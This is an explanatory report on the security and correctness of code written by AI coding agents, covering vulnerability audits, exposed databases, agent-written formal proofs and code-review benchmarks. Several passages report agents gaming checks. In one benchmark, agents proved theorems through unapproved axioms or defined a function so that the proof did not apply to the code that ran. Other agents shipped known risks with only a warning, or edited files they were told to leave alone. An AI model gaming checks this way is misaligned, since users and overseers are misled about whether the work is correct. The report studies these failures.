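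One application went live with temporary sign-in code that looked up a user by email address and logged them in without checking a password. According to a comment in the code, the check would be added once the database could store passwords. Anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. A demo wouldn't reveal this flaw, because legitimate users could still log in.

In another application, the login service kept returning an error, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a username and password written in the code. In a third, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. Its error handling hid the failure, and the application went on storing secrets without effective encryption. In a fourth, the agent saved database backups in the project's folder and expected the user to keep them private, but the user published the whole folder.

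The largest category is the least certain. Deng and colleagues usually had the code and its history but not the user's conversation with the agent, and they acknowledge that they could identify insecure instructions only when the project's files preserved them. For the same reason, they couldn't always tell whether a user had asked for a missing protection. In some of the 658, the user may have asked and the agent applied the request incompletely, as it did with the clinic's third rule.

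### What happens when another agent does the same job?

Deng and colleagues then chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline setup used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with an ordinary harness and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other setups each changed one part of this baseline. They ran each of the eight setups three times per vulnerability, for 210 runs per setup and 1,680 in total.

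| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Harness includes security guidance | 25 (11.9%) |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 (39.5%) |
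| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, and the clinic's manager can easily add this to her request. It worked particularly well for protections that nobody had requested, where the rate fell from 24% to 6%. Security guidance in the harness lowered the rate by about as much overall, but it made no difference to forgotten temporary code, which recurred in 6 of 21 runs with or without the guidance.

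Detailed technical instructions made security much worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgement about security. The instructions never mentioned the protection at issue, so this result is consistent with the evidence that listing security requirements helps.

The differences of three points or less could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that asking an agent to review its own changes helps, or that Sol and Terra differ in safety.

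In 90 of the 434 runs where the vulnerability returned, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, which doesn't help an owner who doesn't read the code. Deng and colleagues suggest that a harness should not let an agent finish a task while a known risk is unresolved. That seems sensible, but it would not help in the other 344 runs.

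The baseline doesn't show that newer agents avoid three quarters of these vulnerabilities, because the experiment used 70 cases that an agent had already got wrong, and that agent might not have repeated every mistake either. In 22% of cases, three attempts at the same task with the same arrangement didn't all have the same result. The researchers also looked only for the original vulnerability, so a change that prevented it may have introduced others, as when Andročec's security paragraph led agents to install more packages with known faults.

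### How far can the audit be trusted?

To check whether their method missed many vulnerabilities, Deng and colleagues first tried it on Juice Shop, a practice web shop made deliberately vulnerable, and it found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Juice Shop is a popular teaching tool with many published solutions, and the models are likely to have seen some of them in training. However, some of the known vulnerabilities were disclosed after the training ended.

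Second, two security researchers from outside the project audited 20 of the applications without seeing the existing reports, and found nothing new. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of applications in which such reviewers would find something new is 3/20, or 15%. Deng and colleagues call this the miss rate, but it isn't a limit on the share of vulnerabilities missed, and it doesn't account for faults that the reviewers missed too.

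False alarms would matter more to the headline figure, and the people who designed the method also made the final judgements. Their separate verdicts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 91% is also fairly robust, because a typical vulnerable application had six vulnerabilities and would still count if several were false alarms. But it includes any application whose only fault was minor, such as poor security logging. For a clinic, the 64% with broken access control is probably more useful.

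*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* covers only two agents, Claude Code and Lovable, and only applications whose owners published the code. Private business applications could be more secure if a professional checks them, or less secure if nobody outside the business reviews them. The results for the two agents were broadly similar, which is some evidence that they apply to other tools.

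The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with human-written software. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, which ranks the most common security faults in web applications. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in Deng and colleagues' study. But the datasets differ in scope and in how testers looked for faults, and Deng and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. Four AI audits of the source code, followed by attacks on the live site, would probably find many faults in human-written applications too. To find out whether agents do worse than people, researchers would need to run the same audit on human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose.

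### Databases that anyone can read

Many applications built with Lovable have little or no server code of their own. The page in the user's browser sends requests straight to a database service, most often Supabase, using a key that anyone can find in the page. Supabase is designed to work this way. The protection has to come from row-level security, which is rules inside the database that determine which rows each person may read or change. For example, the clinic could let a patient read a row only if she has logged in and the row carries her patient number. Without such rules, a stranger can copy the key from the page and request the whole table.

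On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that Lovable's applications often had inadequate access rules, which let strangers read sensitive data and insert their own (*Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). Superblocks, a software vendor, reports that more than 170 applications were exposed and that testers retrieved data including phone numbers, payment status and secret keys (*Lovable Vulnerability Explained*).

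Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record. A spokesperson made a similar argument in 2026 after Red Access reported thousands of exposed applications, according to eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*. This may be right contractually, but a customer who uses Lovable to avoid programming is unlikely to know that row-level security exists, let alone how to check it.

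The same mistake exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the company's researchers found the site's Supabase key within minutes by browsing normally. The database had no row-level security, so the key gave them access to 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other companies' services. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over any account on the site.

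Moltbook fixed the problem in four rounds. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 Moltbook had secured three tables, and at 00:13 it secured four more. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still edit any post, and proved it by changing one. Moltbook blocked that at 00:44, but six minutes later Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. The last fix came at 01:00. Three hours is a fast response, but each of the first three fixes dealt only with what Wiz had just reported. Listing every table and testing reading and writing on each one would have been safer.

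Wiz's account doesn't establish that anyone exploited the vulnerability maliciously. Most of the evidence in this area likewise shows what strangers could have taken, but seldom whether they took anything.

Surveys suggest that the problem is still widespread. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes an analysis by the German security firm Crissy Field with the newspaper Handelsblatt. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages from December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, which can be legitimate, as when a shop displays its products. But 7,403, or 21% of the projects examined, sent records with email addresses. Some of those may be ordinary contact details, but others, such as the ones in a forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles, clearly weren't.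 The analysis also found more than 200,000 chat messages.

Another security company, UpGuard, started from about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases that strangers could read. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, reports that more than half appeared to hold personal data. UpGuard mostly judged this from the names of tables and columns, but it checked several databases more closely. One held records of 65,467 users of an adult-content service, including details from identity documents. Another, connected to an African country's consular service, exposed the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people. The total includes applications that people wrote themselves, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes agents made.

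Since 30 May 2026, Supabase has been phasing in a default setting that stops new tables from automatically becoming reachable from outside. It planned to extend the setting to existing projects on 30 October. Antipov notes that tables that already existed keep their old permissions, so an application built before the change can stay open to outside access until somebody checks it.

A developer could run that check for the clinic's manager in an afternoon by taking the key from the page and trying to read and change every table, first without logging in and then as a patient who shouldn't have access. Row-level security could also protect the clinic's old address if the server queries the database as the logged-in patient. If the server uses a master key that bypasses row-level security, the old address will still return anyone's record.

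These surveys don't measure how often live applications behave incorrectly, because outsiders can count exposed databases but can't see a double booking or a wrongly paid refund.

### How many published vulnerabilities come from AI-written code?

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with known vulnerabilities and checks whether AI tools helped introduce them. For each public report, it finds the change that fixed the fault, then searches the code's history for the change that introduced it. It counts the case if that earlier change carries the signature of an AI tool. By 24 March 2026, it had listed 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity, from 46,831 reports.

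The ratio of 78 to 46,831, less than 0.2%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes, because only 24% of the reports came with a fix that the tracker could follow, and many developers remove agents' signatures. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound and that the true number is probably five to ten times higher. That multiplier is little more than an informed guess, because he based it on projects like OpenClaw. OpenClaw has more than 300 security reports and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but the team could confirm an agent's involvement in only about 20 of those reports.

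The number of cases rose from about 18 in the last seven months of 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly figures for 2026 as 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

Confirmed cases could have risen without agents' code becoming less secure. More people were using agents, and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the monthly number of new CVE entries of all kinds doubled during 2026. OpenClaw also accounts for roughly a quarter of the confirmed cases, so part of the rise may be due to the number of people searching that one popular project for faults.

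Some entries in the catalogue aren't real. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from a single source, yet they had reached the US government's database. Georgia Tech's method should exclude most fake entries like these, because a flaw that never existed has no fix to trace.

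Even a perfect count would be little help in judging the security of the clinic's application. CVE entries mostly cover software that many people install, such as OpenClaw. If an agent leaves a security flaw in one clinic's private booking application, the flaw will probably never get an entry, even if someone exploits it.

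## Can a proof of correctness replace testing?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Tests, exploits and audits check only some cases. If the clinic had a proof that its scheduling code never double-books a clinician, nobody would need to test that code for double bookings. But someone would still have to check that the specification matches the manager's rule and everything outside the code behaves as the proof assumes.

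The specification must be a logical statement precise enough for a computer to work with. The proof is a chain of steps leading from the program's code to that statement. In systems such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an agent writes the proof. In others, such as Dafny, an automatic solver finds much of it. A proof checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust an agent that writes a proof. Lean's checker, the kernel, is small, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it, so people can check an important proof more than once.

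*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is still rare in large part because people have had to write the proofs by hand. Agents could remove that obstacle.

### Proving that nobody is double-booked

The clinic's first rule is that no clinician has two appointments at the same time. Stated precisely, this means that for any two appointments with the same clinician, with start times s₁ and s₂ and end times e₁ and e₂,

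e₁ ≤ s₂ or e₂ ≤ s₁.

There are far too many possible calendars to check one by one, but a proof needs only two steps. The first shows that an empty calendar satisfies the rule. The second shows that if a calendar satisfies the rule, it still does after any single booking, move or cancellation. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of these actions. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant.

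For the clinic's code, the second step works for bookings and cancellations but not for moves. The failed proof would reveal the rescheduling fault, but the clinic's application has four others:

| Fault | Would trying to prove this rule expose it? |
|---|---|
| Back-to-back appointments refused | No, because refusing too many bookings never causes an overlap |
| No overlap check on moves | Yes |
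| Simultaneous requests for one slot | Only if the proof covers requests that run at the same time |
| No ownership check at the old address | No, because the rule is about times and not about who may see records |
| Refunds on too little notice | No, because the rule doesn't mention refunds |

As with property-based tests, the specification needs a second property, that the application accepts any appointment that overlaps no other. Trying to prove this would expose the back-to-back fault. Trying to prove a third property, that patients get a refund if and only if they give at least 24 hours' notice, would expose the refund fault. But if the agent writes that property from its own misreading of the rule, the proof can succeed even though the application follows the wrong rule.

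The proof also relies on assumptions about things outside the code. It might treat each booking as a single step, which would hide the simultaneous-booking fault. It assumes that the database stores what the server sends, and that nobody edits the calendar except through the application.

### Can agents write whole projects with proofs?

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested agents on 43 projects based on real software, including tools for encryption, scheduling and blockchain contracts. Thirty came from Python libraries and 13 from projects already written in Dafny, Verus or Coq. Agents translated each project into Lean in stages, and a person had to approve each stage before the next began. The Dafny, Verus and Coq projects already had formal specifications to translate. For the Python projects, an agent drafted specifications in ordinary language from the documentation and tests,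 then put them into logic after a person approved them. Together, the translated projects have 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. In a simple banking example, one specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero.

Vero has two modes. In proof-only mode, the agent receives working code and must prove that it meets every specification. In code-and-proof mode, the agent also writes the code. Each run lasted up to 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex at two levels of reasoning effort, and the two Claude models ran in Claude Code at the higher level.

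| Model and effort | Projects completed, code and proof | Projects completed, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 | 47% |

Only complete solutions count, because any unproved specification leaves room for a bug that a proof would have ruled out, and an agent can raise a partial score by proving the easy specifications. Counting proved specifications can rank models differently from counting completed projects. When writing its own code, GPT-5.5 at medium effort proved more specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 but completed a quarter as many projects. However, a missing proof is weaker evidence of a fault than a failed test, because the code may be correct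 even if the agent failed to prove it.

Ten of the projects were not completed by any configuration in either mode. In one of them, a savings contract on a blockchain, all eight runs proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concerned a single operation, while the six concerned every state that any sequence of operations could produce. The clinic's first rule is of this harder kind, although its proof is fairly short. Current agents can probably do more, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out.

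### Proofs of the wrong thing

Vero's grader rejected 368 results because the proofs depended on unapproved axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most often, the agent had used a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result, bypassing Lean's proof-checking kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why that is risky. In versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, one text function gave an empty result under its logical definition but returned the whole text when compiled. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction, so the company could use it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms reveals when a proof relies on compiled code in this way.

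Ye and colleagues encountered a more elaborate trick while developing the benchmark. An agent had to write a function that finds the route with the lowest total weight through a network. For the proof, it defined the function as whatever answer the specification called correct, which made the theorem true by definition. It then told Lean to run a different, ordinary algorithm instead. That algorithm matched the reference program on 20,440 generated networks, so it would have passed testing, but the proof did not apply to the code that ran. The grader now rejects this kind of substitution.

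A genuine proof can also accompany unusable code. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, using a fast but complicated algorithm. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. This let them prove all 19 specifications. No configuration had proved seven of these, mainly about finding the lowest cost, for the original algorithm. None of the specifications covered speed. If the clinic used the replacement program to assign forty clinicians to forty shifts, the program would have to try about 8 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements, which is too many to finish in practice.

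### Should benchmarks require proofs?

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) argues that adding more tests can't close the gap between passing tests and being correct. For example, if a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Better tests can find more faults, but no finite set of tests covers an unlimited range of inputs.

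One experiment measured how often models can prove their own code correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for two collections of small Lean tasks, and 382 of the programs passed their tests. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove a program correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. The models proved 66 programs correct and none wrong, leaving 316 undecided.

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 316 programs are probably correct. They say the experiment measures missing evidence, since users have no proof on which to trust those programs. That description is fair, but the experiment therefore provides no example of an incorrect program passing a test.

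Amrollahi and colleagues also examined six real bugs from SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in a function that should list the rearrangements of a sequence in which every item changes place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the original, so it went wrong only when the original was unsorted. A one-line specification distinguishes the faulty code from the repaired code. But the researchers wrote each specification after learning what the bug was, and by then a single test with an unsorted sequence would have caught this one too.

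Another objection is that agents can game proofs as well as tests, for example by writing a specification that any program satisfies. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that people can review a specification more easily than a set of tests, because it is one exact statement. This may be true of a single short property. But after people had reviewed Vero's specifications, agents helped find 38 defective ones. One pair required programs to handle an equals sign in incompatible ways. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before the main evaluation.

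Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *SWE-Proof* that proofs catch errors that tests miss. They produced formal specifications for all 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's repairs that passed every hidden test still violated the specification on some input. Giving the agent a correct specification raised the share of problems it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. Those specifications drew on the correct repair and the hidden tests, so part of the gain probably came from telling the agent more precisely what to build.

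When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Amrollahi and colleagues reasonably recommend that coding benchmarks include some tasks requiring proofs, and they don't propose abandoning tests. SWE-Proof suggests that the difficult part for the clinic would be getting the specification right.

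### Where verified software has failed

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used the testing tool Csmith on CompCert and ten other compilers, and found crashes and wrong translations in all of them. Six of CompCert's wrong translations came from its unverified front end, which reads the source code. One of these errors made the compiler treat "−1 is at most 1" as false. Two further bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so the proof was valid for a processor without that limit.

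CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, about six years of computer time had turned up no wrong translations in the development version, the only one of the eleven compilers for which this was true. CompCert never showed the kind of bug that Csmith found in the middle stages of all the others. This is good evidence that verification works, because the testers had no part in writing the proofs and were trying hard to find errors.

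Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Elsewhere, they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the layer connecting the verified code to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived.
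- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could let incorrect programs pass.
- Two were in specifications.

One of those specifications didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee exactly-once execution. The same omission in the clinic's specification could let a verified system charge a patient twice when the network delivers a payment request twice.

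### Larger programs that agents have verified

In early 2026, agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months. On its own, the theorem doesn't show that the program makes data smaller, because it would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged.

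*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked the program with 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the data size stated in the file was enormous, and that the code that reads this size had no proofs.

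In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to write the proofs that verified xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, and the work uncovered 11 bugs. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. So proofs can deal with the kind of timing that causes the clinic's simultaneous-booking fault, if the model of the system describes that timing in enough detail.

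The xv6 theorem limits what may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of the listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output. They haven't proved that one program can't learn another's data, which is the kind of guarantee the clinic needs for patient records. Although they didn't have to read the proofs, they were closely involved in designing the specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

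### Checking the specification itself

*Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Most clinic managers can't read logic, so researchers are looking for ways to check a specification without asking them to. Lean and similar systems reject malformed specifications, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that a well-formed specification may still not match what the user wanted.

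*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the specification described removing the last. The accompanying program passed verification, as did the programs for all 182 defective specifications in the Dafny part of the test.

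On the Dafny examples, the method caught 94.5% of the defective specifications and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. On Lean it caught 88.4% of the defective ones, fewer than the 95.9% caught by a single model given both texts and the same list of things to look for. The method's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The examples were textbook programs and competition mathematics with planted defects, which may be easier to spot than a real misunderstanding. The method could still suit the clinic's refund rule, because "cancelled on an earlier date" and "cancelled at least 24 hours ahead" are visibly different in English.

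Other methods look for disagreement or for gaps. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model translate a request separately into two formal languages, and accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. A model that misread the refund rule in the same way both times would still pass. This risk is real, because changing the programming language often left the failures unchanged in the missile experiment with coding agents. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a request into single requirements, tests the specification against each, and repairs only the part that fails.

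Mutation testing can also check a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a verified program and checks whether verification then fails. A developer could do the same for the clinic by deleting the overlap check from the booking code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't forbid double bookings. This method can reveal that a specification is too weak, but not that it states the wrong refund rule.

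Some requirements are hard to put into logic, such as that an elderly patient should be able to find the cancel button. Others depend on companies the clinic doesn't control. A proof about refunds has to make assumptions about the payment service, such as that it never processes the same refund twice, and only testing or the company's own guarantee can support them. A developer can check the refund rule with the manager without having her read any logic, by asking her about a specific case, such as the Monday evening cancellation, and comparing her answer with what the specification requires.

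## Can human or AI reviewers catch what tests miss?

In code review, someone other than the author reads the code and decides whether to accept it. A reviewer may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, and can judge qualities that tests rarely measure, such as whether the design is sensible, whether the code is needlessly complicated, and whether it does what the customer wanted.

A test can expose the clinic's rescheduling fault, but a reviewer would also ask why booking and moving an appointment use separate code. If they shared code that included the overlap check, a developer couldn't forget the check in one of them. The reviewer might also ask why the old address still exists when no page uses it. Deleting it would remove the ownership fault without anyone having to write a check.

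Reviewers also consider maintainability, which is how easily someone can change the code later without breaking it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of what the program prints today would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to also save warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning.

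FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. The benchmark's tasks and marking criteria come from maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. A solution scores zero if it has any fault for which the maintainer would reject it. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code and requires them to fail. This simple check catches tests that would pass whatever the agent did.

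### How long would it take to read everything?

Reading speed depends heavily on the code, but suppose a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour. Anthropic's C compiler, which agents wrote in two weeks, has 100,000 lines and would take her 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. Even at twice that speed, she would need more than six weeks.

The clinic's application is probably much smaller. If it has 8,254 lines, the median in Deng and colleagues' study, a full review would take about 41 hours. The clinic might pay for that once, but somebody also has to read every large change the agent makes afterwards.

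Agents' changes can be very large. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes that five agents and a group of people proposed to public projects. The median change was 52 lines for people and 495 for Claude Code. Claude Code's changes also waited longest for a person to look at them, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four for the other agents. Kraishan thinks the size of the changes is a plausible reason for the wait.

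### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's judgement. In the first comparison, reported in *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time.

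METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use as it stood. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one still didn't do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time the original developers took to do these tasks from the start.

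For the second comparison, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Nobody told the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34%, for example, would count as 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

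Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the true share of acceptable changes is lower than METR's figure. The tests seldom rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one of those tasks.

Some of the rejected changes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which wouldn't affect the clinic's patients today. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

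### What happens to accepted code?

Kraishan followed accepted changes for 90 days to see whether developers reverted (undid) them. The data cover December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Share of changes accepted | Share of accepted changes with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
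| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up changes per line than people's code.

These results are consistent with METR's because the revert figures cover only changes that somebody had accepted. More than half of Copilot's proposals, for example, were never accepted. Review may have removed many of the bad changes, so an owner who accepts everything her agent writes can't rely on the figures for reassurance. People may also give different agents different kinds of tasks, which could explain some of the gap between Codex and Devin.

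The revert figures are approximate. For each proposal, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the messages on later changes to that file for mentions of reverting. This misses faulty code that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count some reverts of other changes to the same file.

Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that suggest a security problem, such as a password written into a program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Like other static analysis, this search reveals little about missing permission checks.

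In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related changes among more than 33,000 made by agents. Maintainers accepted these less often than other changes and took longer over them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, but a change can also wait a long time because nobody wants to deal with it.

Rejection was linked more to a change's complexity and wordiness than to whether it mentioned a security topic. Rejecting code that is too complicated to check makes sense, but a short, tidy change can also be dangerous, as the example of the clinic's old address shows.

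### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer can read 100,000 lines of code without tiring, and it does well when it has a definite rule to check. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 20 programming projects, then evaluated the work with both tests and a model that reviewed the code. The model found violations that the tests couldn't detect. Some agents had used forbidden libraries, altered files they were supposed to leave alone, or finished their work without submitting it. The model agreed with human experts 85% of the time on whether a submission broke a rule.

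Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder, and estimates of how well AI reviewers do it vary widely:

- *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI reviewers identified about 40% of its issues. A second agent revised the code using only the review, and tests then showed whether the revision had dealt with the problem.
- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced known bugs back to the changes that had introduced them. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.
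- Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of them, counting only its five most serious comments on each change.

The three benchmarks use different bugs and reviewers, so their results don't contradict one another. Newer models are clearly better at finding bugs. In the third study, Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months before Opus 5, found 47.7% of the bugs.

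In that study, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting a change and 64.2% of the bugs that emerged later. The second figure is good evidence that AI review can catch bugs that the projects' usual checks missed. But people eventually noticed every bug in the benchmark, and an AI reviewer might do worse on bugs that nobody has found yet.

Results were up to 25.5 points lower on private code from one large company. The models can't have seen that code in training, but Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that can be recognised only with wider knowledge of the project. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes and when the evidence was spread over distant parts of the code. The clinic's rescheduling fault is an example of the second problem, because the code for moving an appointment looks complete to anyone who hasn't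 seen the check in the code for creating one. The reviewers mostly read and searched the code and seldom ran it. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

If two reviewers each missed 28% of bugs independently, only 8% would escape both. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably higher.

False alarms are less well measured. A reviewer that makes five comments succeeds in this benchmark if one of them identifies the bug, even if the other four are wrong. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 changes at a company, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. A false alarm may do more than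 waste time for someone like the clinic's manager, who can't judge the comments herself and may tell the agent to change code that was correct.

### Is a different model a better reviewer?

Reviewers' false alarms can do harm, as an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shows. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, they gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and either approved it or wrote a new version. The researchers used hidden tests to check the final programs.

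| Author | Reviewer | Correct without review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
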